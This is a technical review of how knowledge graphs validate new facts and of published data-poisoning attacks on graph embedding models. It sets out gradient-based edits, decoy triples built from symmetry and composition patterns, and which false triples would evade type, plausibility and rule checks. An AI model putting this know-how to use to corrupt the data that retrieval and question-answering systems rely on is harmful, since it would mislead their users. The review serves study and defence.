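# False facts built to pass a knowledge graph's checks: attacks on graph embeddings and graph-based question answering

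## Knowledge graphs and the checks a new fact must pass

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, cities, companies or diseases, and each labelled edge records a relation between two of them. An edge and its two nodes form a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Lisbon, located in, Portugal) or (Ana, citizen of, Portugal). Google introduced the term in 2012, and DBpedia, YAGO and Wikidata are among the best-known open graphs. Search engines, recommendation systems and question-answering programs use facts from these graphs. Some language models also answer from triples that a retrieval program fetches.

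The format of a triple doesn't guarantee that it is true, and a true triple can become false without any attack if the world changes and the triple isn't updated. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a survey by Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo (2025) of how well graph models stand up to errors and attacks, uses (Biden, presidentOf, USA) as its example triple. The triple was correct when they submitted the survey in September 2024 but out of date when the journal published it in October 2025.

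### Gaps, errors and outside edits

Software builds most large knowledge graphs. According to Paulheim's *Knowledge Graph Refinement*, it usually either starts from semi-structured sources such as Wikipedia or harvests the web with statistical and linguistic methods. Both approaches trade completeness against correctness, because accepting only high-confidence extractions leaves out most facts, while accepting more lets in errors. Xue and Zou (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Quality Management*, trace these errors both to the sources and to the later steps of extracting and merging facts.

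Large knowledge graphs normally follow the open world assumption, under which a missing triple may be false or just not recorded yet. If the graph has no triple for Ana's birthplace, for example, that doesn't rule out any particular city. The closed world assumption instead treats every missing triple as false. This suits an airline's own timetable, but it would be useless for checking additions to a general graph, because every new fact is missing until somebody adds it.

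A knowledge graph has to take in triples that it does not already contain, and many graphs take them from strangers. Wikidata accepts edits from volunteers, so vandals can write to it directly. If a graph is harvested from the web, anyone who can publish or alter a page that the harvester reads can add a triple indirectly. People cannot vet millions of triples by hand, so maintainers rely on validators, which are automatic checks that accept, flag or reject a triple before any other program uses it.

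The type check, the plausibility score and the rule check are three common validators that need only the graph. In an invented example, Ana was born in Lisbon, but the graph lacks that triple. It does record that Ana is a person and a citizen of Portugal, that Lisbon, Porto and Madrid are cities, that Lisbon and Porto are in Portugal, and that Madrid is in Spain. Someone submits two false triples, (Ana, born in, Porto) and (Ana, born in, Madrid).

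### The type check

A relation usually has a domain, the class its heads belong to, and a range, the class its tails belong to. For "born in", the domain is person and the range is city. A type check compares the two ends of a new triple with those classes. (Lisbon, born in, Ana) fails at both ends. Both false triples about Ana pass, since she is a person and Porto and Madrid are cities.

Declaring a domain and a range for a relation does not by itself make a graph reject facts that break them. In RDF Schema, a standard vocabulary for such declarations on the web, software uses them to infer new facts. If somebody adds (Ana, born in, Fado), where Fado is a style of music, a program that follows RDF Schema concludes that Fado is a city. To have the fact rejected, the maintainers have to add a further rule. They can state that nothing is both a city and a style of music, which makes the conclusion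 a contradiction. Or they can write a validating schema in a language such as SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a recommendation of the W3C, the web's standards body. A SHACL schema lists conditions that nodes of a given class must meet, and software reports every node that breaks one.

Some systems replace the yes-or-no test with a score. Zhao and colleagues' TransT, described in Sharma and colleagues' survey, scores how well the types of the head and tail suit the relation, so a person is a more credible subject for "was born in" than a book. It then combines this score with a measure of how well the written descriptions of the two entities match. A graded test helps where the schema is incomplete, but on types alone it is no better than the strict test at separating Porto from Madrid, because both are cities.

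### The plausibility score

Telling one city from another takes information about how entities connect. A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) is a model that compresses this information into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The model has one vector for each entity and, in most designs, one for each relation. It combines the three vectors of a triple into a single number, the plausibility score. A higher score means the triple better fits the patterns in the graph the model was trained on. Real models commonly use vectors of fifty to a thousand numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the idea.

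The simplest of the well-known models is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed in 2013. TransE treats a relation as a step from one point to another. Start at the head, take the step that belongs to the relation, and the landing point should lie near the tail. The score is the distance by which the step misses, with a minus sign in front:

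score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Here h, r and t are the vectors of the head, the relation and the tail, and the double bars give the length of the vector inside them. A perfect fit scores 0, and anything else scores lower. If Ana is at (1, 1) and "born in" is the step (1, 0), the landing point is (2, 1), and the three cities score as follows.

| Candidate birthplace | Vector | Distance from (2, 1) | Score |
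|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon (true) | (2, 0.9) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Porto (false) | (2, 1.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Madrid (false) | (2, 3) | 2.0 | −2.0 |

A validator accepts a fact only if its score passes a cut-off. A cut-off of −0.5 rejects Madrid but accepts Porto. A stricter cut-off of −0.05 rejects Porto but would also reject Lisbon. Porto and Lisbon tie exactly only because of the numbers chosen for this example. A trained model would score one of them slightly higher, and not necessarily Lisbon.

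This happens because of how the vectors are trained. A graph contains no list of false facts, so the training program makes some by taking a triple from the graph and swapping its head or tail for another entity. It treats the result as false if the graph does not contain it, then adjusts the vectors until the recorded triples score higher than the made-up ones. Entities with similar edges, such as two large Portuguese cities, tend to end up with similar vectors. Training can also lower the score of a true fact that is missing from the graph. Suppose the graph records that Ana's neighbour Rui was born in Lisbon, but not that Ana was too. The program may swap Ana in for Rui, find no such triple, and treat the true fact as false.

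Sharma and colleagues describe a KGE model's output as a signal of how likely a triple is to be true. This description holds only to the extent that true facts resemble the recorded facts and false ones do not. The score responds to how odd a triple looks, so it is better at exposing the false Madrid triple than the false Porto triple, which looks ordinary.

More elaborate systems build on the same quantity. CKRL, a method by Xie and colleagues that the survey also covers, gives every triple a confidence value and updates it during training. The value shrinks by a fixed proportion when the triple fits TransE's step badly and rises by a fixed amount when it fits. Training then gives less weight to triples with low confidence. CKRL also uses a second measure, which depends on whether other routes through the graph connect the same two entities and how often such routes accompany the relation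 in question. This measure adds wider context, but that context still comes from the graph.

A model like TransE has vectors only for entities that were in the graph when it was trained, so it cannot score a triple about a village the graph has never contained. Its owners would have to retrain it first, and by then the new triple may be part of the training data.

### The rule check

A rule check tests whether a triple agrees with logical rules. Experts write some rules by hand, and programs mine others from the graph by searching for regularities. *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013) presented an influential rule-mining system of the same name. On its *AMIE* page, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics gives the sample rule that two people who have a child in common are married to each other. This rule has many exceptions, and the institute says only that such people are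 "frequently married". Each mined rule therefore comes with a measure of its reliability.

That measure is the rule's confidence, the share of its predictions that hold. AMIE searches for rules by starting from a conclusion, such as "x is a citizen of z", and adding conditions one at a time. Adding a condition cannot increase the rule's support, which is the number of correct predictions it makes. AMIE can therefore stop extending a rule once its support drops below a threshold, which keeps an otherwise enormous search manageable.

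When a graph is incomplete, it is hard to tell how often a rule holds. Suppose a rule predicts a citizenship for 1,000 people. The graph confirms the prediction for 600 of them, lists only some other country for 100, and lists no citizenship for the remaining 300. Counting every unconfirmed prediction as wrong gives a confidence of 60 per cent, but this penalises the rule for facts missing from the graph. AMIE instead makes the partial completeness assumption. It treats a person's list of citizenships as complete if the graph has at least one, and leaves the person out of the count if it has none. Confidence is then 600 out of 700, or about 86 per cent.

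A validator can apply the rule that people are citizens of the country containing their birthplace. If the triple (Ana, born in, Porto) is added, the rule predicts that Ana is a citizen of Portugal, which the graph already records. If (Ana, born in, Madrid) is added instead, the rule predicts that she is a citizen of Spain. The graph lists only Portuguese citizenship for her, so under the partial completeness assumption the prediction fails and the validator flags the triple.

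The flag is only a good guess, because a real person born in Madrid to Portuguese parents would trip the same check, as would a dual citizen whose second citizenship nobody had recorded. A maintainer who rejects such triples outright will lose some true facts, and one who only flags them needs someone to review the flags. The false triple about Porto passes all three checks because Ana's citizenship fixes only the country, which the triple has right.

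Since nobody has two birthplaces, maintainers can also use SHACL to limit each person to one "born in" triple. The limit would catch the false triple giving Ana's birthplace as Porto only if the graph already held the true one, Lisbon. It does not, so Porto is added. When somebody later submits Lisbon, the validator finds that Ana already has a birthplace and reports a violation. Maintainers might instead write the limit into an ontology (a formal description of the graph's vocabulary from which software draws inferences). The common web standards do not assume that different names stand for different things, so a program given both triples may conclude that Lisbon and Porto are the same city.

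### Internal and external checks

The type check, the plausibility score and the rule check are internal checks, which use only the graph's own types, patterns and rules. An external check compares a triple with something outside the graph, such as its source, an official table or another database. Xue and Zou credit this division to Paulheim, and later work on error detection uses it routinely. Melo and Paulheim (2017), for example, rank a graph's triples by how likely they are to be wrong, using only the links between entities and the entities' types. They leave out text, numerical values and outside sources so that the method will run on as many graphs as possible. *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection in noisy Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives an example of each kind. SDValidate is internal and uses the distribution of types characteristic of each relation,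 while DeFacto is external and uses the ways ordinary text expresses a relation.

Internal checks are convenient because they take few resources, run on any triple whose entities are already in the graph, and don't require a trustworthy registry for every relation. But their patterns and rules come from the graph itself, so they depend on most of it being right. Xue and Zou warn that real knowledge graphs are often so noisy that this assumption, which older data-cleaning methods relied on, may fail.

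In Ana's case, the internal checks cannot help even though the graph is entirely accurate, because nothing in it bears on the choice between Lisbon and Porto. A birth register would settle the matter, but external checks depend on the reliability of their sources. If a harvester read Porto on a web page, comparing the triple with that page will catch a misreading but not a false page. Some methods, called fact finders, therefore weigh sources against each other. They link each source to the facts it supports and compute two interdependent scores, one for the credibility of the fact and one for the trustworthiness of the source. A crude version gives a source more trust simply for making more claims, and at least one variant corrects for this.

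Graph databases can also store the triples from each source in a separate named graph, so maintainers can treat a doubtful source differently from a good one or remove its triples later. This works only if they record each triple's source when they add it.

### Who attacks, and with what

So far the false triples about Ana could be honest mistakes. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately changes the data that a system learns from or retrieves, so that the system later gives wrong outputs. In the attacks on KGE models that Sharma and colleagues review, the attacker adds, deletes or alters triples, usually to raise the plausibility score of a chosen false fact or to lower that of a chosen true one. A minority of attacks aim to make the model worse in general. Depending on where it is used, a poisoned graph may cause a question-answering program to give a wrong answer or a recommendation system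 to rank a product higher.

Researchers describe an attacker by resources and knowledge. The most important resource is the budget, the number of edges or documents the attacker may add for one target. An attack that needs five hundred added triples is much harder to carry out than one that needs a single triple, because edits take effort and a burst of them may attract attention.

A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters, and so in Ana's case can compute the −0.1 for Porto before submitting anything. A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters, but might well guess that two cities in the same country will get similar scores, or train a substitute model on similar data and test candidates on it.

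An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, with or without access to the model's parameters. Someone who has read a published description of a graph's validators but has never seen the model can be both adaptive and black-box. Such an attacker would know to submit Porto, because the validators would reject Madrid. Getting Porto accepted is little help, though, if the attacker needs the graph to return Madrid.

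Published attacks on knowledge graphs differ a good deal in how much the attacker knows and which checks the false facts must pass. They bear on whether a check limits what a capable attacker who knows it can achieve, or only reveals what a false triple must look like.

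## Attacks that use the embedding model's own plausibility score

A KGE model learns its vectors from the graph, so anyone who can edit the graph before the next training run can change the plausibility scores. Someone who can also read the vectors can estimate which edits will change the scores most. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build the first dedicated poisoning attack on KGE models.

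Their attacker picks a target triple that is missing from the training graph and wants the retrained model to score it lower or higher. Both added and deleted triples count towards the budget. The graph has no birthplace for Ana, and the toy TransE model gives (Ana, born in, Lisbon) a score of −0.1. Suppose the attacker wants this true fact to score badly, so that a program that fills gaps in the graph won't suggest it.

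### The direct attack

Zhang and colleagues try to move entity vectors and leave relation vectors alone. Freebase, a large collaborative graph, had over 30 million entities but only 1,345 relation types. Each relation therefore appears in many facts, and a handful of edits will hardly move its vector. Most entities appear in far fewer facts, so their vectors are easier to move.

The attacker begins by finding the direction in which to push the head's vector. The derivative of the score with respect to that vector points towards the steepest rise, so the attacker goes the opposite way:

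shift = −(step size) × ∂score(h, r, t)/∂h

Ana is at (1, 1) and "born in" adds (1, 0), so her landing point is (2, 1), just above Lisbon at (2, 0.9). The score for Lisbon falls fastest if Ana moves straight up. With a step size of 1, she would move to (1, 2) and her landing point to (2, 2), and the score for Lisbon would drop to −1.1.

The attacker can't write the new vector into the model, and has to find edits that will make training produce it. Zhang and colleagues give every possible edit a number, the perturbation benefit score. For adding a triple with the same head it is

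benefit = λ₂ × score(h + shift, r′, t′) − λ₃ × score(h, r′, t′)

where λ₂ and λ₃ are weights. The benefit is high if the triple fits the vector's intended position well and its present position badly, because training on such a triple pulls the vector the right way. For deletions the formula works in reverse. The best triple to delete fits well now and would fit badly after the shift, since it helps to hold the vector where it is. The attacker ranks the candidates and makes as many of the top edits as the budget allows.

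With both weights set to 1, the two false birthplaces from the earlier example come out as follows.

| Triple to add | Score now | Score after the shift | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, born in, Porto) | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| (Ana, born in, Madrid) | −2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The attack would add Madrid, which a plausibility check with a cut-off of −0.5 rejects, instead of Porto, which the same check accepts. The formula's second term ranks an addition higher when its current score is low, so the top-ranked additions tend to be ones that the unpoisoned model scores badly.

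An attacker who knew about the check could drop every candidate below the cut-off and take the best of the rest. In the toy model, though, no triple that passes a cut-off of −0.5 has a positive benefit when the step size is 1. The attacker would have to use a smaller step, which would push Ana's vector less. Zhang and colleagues did not try filtering candidates this way, and they ran no validator on the triples they added.

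### Editing facts further away

They expected that a "data sanity check" might catch the direct attack, because all its edits involve the target's own entities. Their indirect attack edits facts about other entities and relies on training to carry the effect back to the target.

The attacker lists the paths from Ana to entities a chosen number of hops away, called proxies. Working outwards along each path, the attacker computes the shift wanted for Ana, then the shift in her neighbour that would do most to move her that way, and so on to the proxy. The attacker then scores the benefit of edits to the proxy's facts as before, but subtracts a penalty for paths that run through well-connected entities. An entity with many facts hardly moves when one neighbour does, so it passes on little of the effect.

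Zhang and colleagues argue that a user who wants to verify one triple can at best inspect the facts around its head and tail, because the number of facts to inspect grows exponentially with the number of hops. Even someone who found a false triple about Portugal could not tell that Ana was the target. This is a fair argument about a defender who inspects the neighbourhood only after a question arises, but distance does not protect the attacker from a validator that checks every triple on arrival. The experiments also fixed the distance at one hop, which in Ana's case would mean editing facts about Portugal, so the advantage of longer paths is supported only by the argument.

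### Results on FB15K and WN18

Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on two benchmarks of the time, FB15K (a subset of Freebase) and WN18 (a subset of WordNet, a graph of word meanings). They targeted 100 test triples from each, made the edits for all the targets at once, and retrained TransE and two other models, TransR and RESCAL.

To measure the effect, they removed the head or tail of each target, tried every entity in the gap and ranked the results by plausibility score. H@10 is the share of cases where the right entity ranks in the top ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the right entity's rank, so first place counts 1 and fourth place counts 0.25. The H@10 figures for TransE are below, with random edits of the same kind and number for comparison.

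| Attack | Graph | Edits per target | H@10 before | After random edits | After chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adding | FB15K | 8 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Direct adding | WN18 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Direct deleting | FB15K | 4 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Direct deleting | WN18 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Indirect adding | FB15K | 60 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Indirect adding | WN18 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
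| Indirect deleting | FB15K | 20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Indirect deleting | WN18 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Direct deletion was by far the strongest attack. On WN18, one deletion per target cut RESCAL's H@10 from 0.72 to 0.05. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to WN18 having far fewer facts per entity, which makes each fact matter more.

Adding false triples had less effect. For TransR on FB15K, eight random additions per target lowered H@10 from 0.52 to 0.42, and eight chosen by the attack lowered it to 0.41. The indirect attacks had even less effect. Sixty additions per target, or 6,000 false triples in all, lowered TransE's score on FB15K by 0.02, while random deletions on the same graph raised it by 0.05. Drops this small are hard to tell from noise, so the paper's claim that the indirect attacks "demonstrate their effectiveness" is generous.

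The paper also claims that the direct budgets are low enough to go unnoticed, but it doesn't test this. All the reported experiments lower the scores of their targets. The method can in principle raise the score of a chosen false fact, but the tables contain no test of that.

### The single most damaging edit

*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) sets a tighter limit of one edit per target. Its method, CRIAGE, considers only triples that share the target's tail. To attack (Ana, born in, Lisbon), it would look for a false fact whose tail is also Lisbon.

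The obvious way to find the worst edit is to try each one and retrain the model every time. On YAGO3-10, a graph with about 123,000 entities, that would mean up to 4.5 million candidates for one target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead estimate the result of retraining. They study DistMult and ConvE, two models that combine the head and relation into a single vector z and multiply it with the tail's vector to get the score. They assume that an added triple moves only the tail's vector, and derive this approximation:

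change in tail's vector ≈ (1 − φ) × (H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

Here z′ is the combined vector of the added triple's head and relation. H, a matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures how strongly the existing facts constrain the tail's embedding. φ is the probability that the model already gives the added triple. Multiplying the result by the target's z gives the estimated change in the target's score.

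Because of the factor (1 − φ), the triples that most easily pass a plausibility check tend to change the model least. The more the model's output disagrees with the graph, the more training adjusts the vectors. If the model already gives the new triple a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. If it gives the triple a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, and the adjustment is 99 times as strong with everything else equal.

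A low plausibility score isn't enough, however, because the push also has to be in a harmful direction. On two small graphs, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked 200 random additions per target and compared the ranking with the true effect of retraining. Ranking by plausibility score alone gave correlations of 0.03 and −0.09, no better than guessing, while ranking by their estimate of the effect gave 0.95 and 0.99.

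Scoring 4.5 million candidates takes a lot of computation even with a quick estimate, so CRIAGE first computes the ideal z′. It then uses a small neural network, trained to run the model backwards, to find a real head and relation that produce something close to z′.

Adding one triple per target reduced the share of all 5,000 YAGO3-10 test facts that DistMult ranked first from 37 to 26.9 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent after a random addition. On WN18 the share fell from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. The attack did more damage to the 100 facts that DistMult had ranked first by the narrowest margin. On YAGO3-10 only 49.3 per cent of these stayed in first place, compared with 87.6 per cent after random additions.

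CRIAGE can attack a true fact by lowering its score or by raising the score of the closest false alternative. Raising the alternative's score moved more true facts out of first place in every test. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute this to the support a true fact gets from other facts. A false fact has no such support, so its score is easier to change. For Ana, it would be easier to raise Porto's score above Lisbon's than to lower Lisbon's.

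Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined samples of the triples CRIAGE chose and found that most were attempts to change the type of the target's tail. If the tail is Lisbon, such a triple might be (Rui, married to, Lisbon), which makes the city look like a person. A strict type check should reject this triple, but software using only RDF Schema would infer that Lisbon is a person, which is roughly the confusion the attacker wants. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not run a type check or any other validator on the triples, and did not report how many violated a type constraint.

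### The same calculation as an explanation and a check

Finding the recorded fact whose removal most changes a prediction is also a way to explain the prediction. CRIAGE showed, for instance, that both models often based their predictions of a person's birthplace on the location of an organisation the person belonged to. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) likewise describes the triples that Zhang and colleagues' attack would delete as the explanation for the model's answer.

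Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the calculation to detect errors. They reasoned that a false triple fits its surroundings badly and so should contribute little to the model's other predictions. They took 100 facts, planted one random false triple next to each, retrained DistMult and then picked the neighbour with the least influence on each fact. This found the planted triple 55 per cent of the time when only its head was random, and 42 per cent when its head and relation both were. Picking the neighbour with the lowest plausibility score found it 26 and 16 per cent of the time, and picking at random found it 19.7 per cent of the time. The plausibility score therefore did worse than chance when the head and relation were both random, perhaps because the model had already trained on the false triple.

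The detector's 55 per cent figure relies on information that no maintainer has, namely that each fact has exactly one false neighbour. Nobody tested the detector on CRIAGE's own attack triples either. It picks the triple with the smallest change in the target's score, but the paper's wording leaves unclear whether the sign of that change counts. If it does, a planted triple that lowers the score would rank lowest of all and be flagged, but if only the size counts, a triple chosen for its great influence would rank near the top and be missed.

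### An attacker who sees only scores

Both 2019 attacks need the model's vectors, which few owners publish. Some later attacks work without them. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses a large language model as the attacker, and *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) chooses its edits with logical rules learned from the graph.

*When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can see only a model's plausibility scores, as might happen when a prediction service returns a score with each answer. This attacker has no target fact and wants to make the model worse in general. The study simulates the service with a substitute model, scores every triple in the training graph, and divides the triples by score into ten equal bands.

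The attacker then picks a band, draws triples from it at random, and replaces the head, relation or tail of each with a random entity or relation from the same graph. For example, (Ana, citizen of, Portugal) might become (Ana, citizen of, Fado). The budgets were 2, 4 and 6 per cent of the training triples, a much larger scale than one or eight edits per target. On FB15k-237, a refined successor to FB15K, even 2 per cent is more than 5,400 edits.

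Memariani and colleagues retrained eight models on five graphs, repeated every setting with six random seeds, and report 9,792 experiments. The table gives their results for DistMult at the 6 per cent budget. The random column shows results for triples drawn from the whole graph, and the last column shows the worst result among the ten bands.

| Graph | Triples per entity | Where the damage was greatest | MRR loss, random triples | MRR loss, worst band |
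|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 103 | Middle to upper bands | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| UMLS | 48 | Middle to upper bands | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 21 | Middle to upper bands | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.6 | Mostly lower bands | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| WN18RR | 2.3 | Mostly lower bands | 12.2% | 13.5% |

In the three dense graphs, removing triples from the seventh to ninth bands often did more damage than removing those from the tenth. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring triples have so much support from similar facts that removing them has little effect, while those just below have less support. In a sparse graph, a low-scoring triple may be one of only two or three facts that fix an entity's vector, so removing it does more harm. This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw on WN18, but it remains a conjecture, and the pattern in the two sparse graphs was less regular.

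The last column makes the method look better than it is. It compares the largest of ten averages, chosen after seeing the results, with a single average for random triples, so some gap would appear even if the bands made no difference. Even so, random triples did better in 5 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. The better evidence is that in the dense graphs the statistically significant drops cluster in neighbouring bands, whereas chance alone would have scattered them. An attacker who knows how dense a graph is could therefore leave out more than half of the triples.

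The attacker uses the scores to choose which true triples to remove, but chooses the replacements at random. On a graph with thousands of entities, most random replacements will pair a relation with the wrong kind of entity, so a type check would stop many of them. Memariani and colleagues assume that a small budget keeps the edits hidden from validators, but they did not run any. Each edit also removes a true triple as it adds a false one, so the results cannot separate the harm from each change. A validator that screens only incoming triples would not restore the true triples that were removed.

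They propose, as future work, that the attacker insert false triples with high scores in place of random ones. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, suggests that this would be a poor way to do general damage. The researchers tested additions and deletions separately, in 5,082 experiments on seven graphs and six models, with budgets of 2 to 10 per cent. They sorted triples by separation margin, which is the triple's score minus the score that only the top 1 per cent of unrecorded tails reach for the same head and relation. A triple with a positive margin therefore outscores nearly all its rivals. Added triples with low margins usually did the most harm. Those with the highest margins rarely did, and they often improved the rankings, perhaps because some were true facts missing from the graph. Among deletions, triples with mid-range margins did the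 most harm. The pattern largely held when substitute models chose the edits without access to the target model's scores. The study ran no validator, but a cut-off on the margin would work much like one, and it would have kept out most of the additions that did the worst damage. It would also have let in Porto as Ana's birthplace. That one error would barely change an average over a whole test set, but it would be enough for an attacker interested in Ana.

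## Attacks that follow the graph's rules and entity types

A KGE model can predict missing facts only because the graph has regularities. For example, people tend to be citizens of the country where they were born, and if one person is married to another, the reverse is also true. Zhang and colleagues chose edits for their effect on one target's vectors, regardless of which regularities they disturbed. Later attacks were designed around these regularities. In several of these attacks, the attacker adds facts that lead the model to infer a false conclusion, which no validator checks because nobody submits it.

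### Promoting a decoy

CRIAGE's tests showed that an attacker can push a true fact out of first place by raising the score of a false rival. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in its attack and calls the false rival a decoy triple. If the target is the true fact (Ana, born in, Lisbon), the decoys could be (Ana, born in, Porto) and (Marta, born in, Lisbon), where Marta was born in Faro. The attacker picks one decoy that replaces the target's subject and one that replaces its object.

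The attacker adds triples that lead the model to infer the decoy, but never adds the decoy itself. The standard test for KGE models removes other recorded facts from a ranking before finding the right answer's position, because ranking another true answer higher isn't a mistake. A decoy in the training graph would also be removed, and the target would keep its position.

The paper's example is a fraud-detection graph of people and bank accounts. The model predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster, although the graph does not contain that fact. The attacker adds triples that connect Karl to Bob, whom nobody suspects, and after retraining the model no longer predicts the affiliation with Joe.

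Bhardwaj and colleagues use three patterns to make such connections. A symmetric relation, such as "affiliated with", holds in both directions. Inverse relations, such as "owns" and "is owned by", describe the same link from opposite ends. In a composition, two relations in a row imply another relation. The table applies each pattern to Karl, using an invented relation, "uses".

| Pattern | Fact to hide | Triples the attacker adds | Decoy the model infers |
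|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) | (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) | (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) |
| Inversion | (Karl, owns, Account42) | (Account42, is owned by, Bob) | (Bob, owns, Account42) |
| Composition | (Karl, affiliated with, Joe) | (Karl, uses, Account42), (Account42, is owned by, Bob) | (Karl, affiliated with, Bob) |

### Choosing the relations and entities

The white-box attacker first chooses relations for the added triples. For symmetry, the attacker reuses the target's relation. For inversion in TransE, which represents a relation as a step, the attacker picks the relation whose vector is closest to the reverse step. If "born in" is (1, 0), that is the relation closest to (−1, 0). For composition, the attacker adds the vectors of every pair of relations and picks the pair whose sum is closest to the target relation's vector. In DistMult, ComplEx and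 ConvE, which multiply vectors instead of adding them, the attacker multiplies each pair's vectors instead.

The attacker then needs a decoy, and the paper tries three ways of finding one. The simplest takes the candidate that the model ranks just below the target, because a small push may be enough to lift it. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to that of the entity it replaces. The most elaborate converts plausibility scores into numbers between 0 and 1 and works out how well the model's own scores obey the pattern:

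truth of the rule = 1 − p(premise) × (1 − p(decoy))

The premise is the fact the attacker would add, and p is the converted score. If the premise gets 0.9 and the decoy 0.1, the rule's truth is 0.19. If both get 0.1, it is 0.91. The attacker picks the decoy that gives the rule the lowest truth value, where the model scores the premise high but the conclusion low.

Unlike CRIAGE's formula, which favours additions that the model scores as improbable, this one favours additions that the model already scores as plausible, which should help them pass a plausibility check. The advantage shrinks when the attacker uses symmetry against DistMult, because DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score. The formula then becomes 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so the attacker ends up with a premise of middling plausibility.

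Composition also needs an entity in the middle, such as the bank account. The attacker computes the same truth value for every possible go-between and now picks the one with the highest, reasoning that it satisfies the rule best. But an if-then rule counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false, so with the decoy fixed, the formula is highest when the premises have the lowest scores. As written, the step therefore leads the attacker to choose an account that the model does not connect with Karl or Bob, and a plausibility check would probably reject those triples. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded from their results that the choice of entities in this step could be improved.

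### Results of the decoy attack

They tested the attack on four models and two benchmarks, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a successor to WN18 that leaves out the inverse relations. For each model and benchmark, they targeted every test triple that the clean model ranked in the top ten, between 1,195 and 5,359 triples. They then added the attack's triples, retrained the model and measured the targets' MRR again. Symmetry and inversion attacks add one triple per decoy, and composition attacks add two. Each figure after an attack is for whichever of the three ways of choosing decoys worked best.

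| Graph | Model | MRR before | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
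| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The symmetry attack did the most damage in every row. On WN18RR, random edits near the targets lowered DistMult only to 0.86 and ConvE to 0.90. On FB15k-237, they lowered ComplEx to 0.54 and ConvE to 0.56, so the inversion and composition attacks did little better than random edits. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a model of such a dense graph draws on many triples for each prediction, and that an attacker would need to add more triples per target.

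The paper claims to beat earlier attacks in all cases, but two of the eight comparisons are practically ties. In those two, an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' attack also lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24 on WN18RR and ComplEx's to 0.51 on FB15k-237. The comparisons use only the best of three methods, which hides some failures. The symmetry attack with the truth formula raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.57, when the aim was to lower it.

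The symmetry attack transferred well because of how the models compute scores. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say that ComplEx and ConvE give them similar scores. Training any of these models on the reversed decoy therefore raises the decoy's score too, whether or not the relation is symmetric in reality.

TransE distinguishes the two directions, but the attack damages it in another way. In the toy model, Ana is at (1, 1), Porto is at (2, 1.1) and "born in" is the step (1, 0). The added triple (Porto, born in, Ana) pulls Ana towards Porto plus the step, which is (3, 1.1). If she moves halfway, her position plus the step becomes (3, 1.05), and the score for Lisbon falls from −0.1 to about −1.0. The attack works by displacing Ana rather than by promoting the decoy, since Porto's score falls just as far.

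The triple (Porto, born in, Ana) also fails a type check at both ends. The same reversal passes in Karl's case because "affiliated with" links people to people. Bhardwaj and colleagues discard added triples that the graph already contains, but they do not filter them by type. Their strongest attack would therefore work against a type check mainly on relations that link entities of the same class.

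Inversion probably did poorly because both benchmarks leave out inverse relations, so the attacker had no true inverse to find. On the older WN18, which keeps them, inversion beat the other attacks against ComplEx.

### One edit near the target

The same group published a simpler attack that year in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021). It allows one edit per target, and the edited triple must share an entity with the target. The attacker looks for the recorded triple that has most influenced the model's prediction and either deletes it or tries to counteract it.

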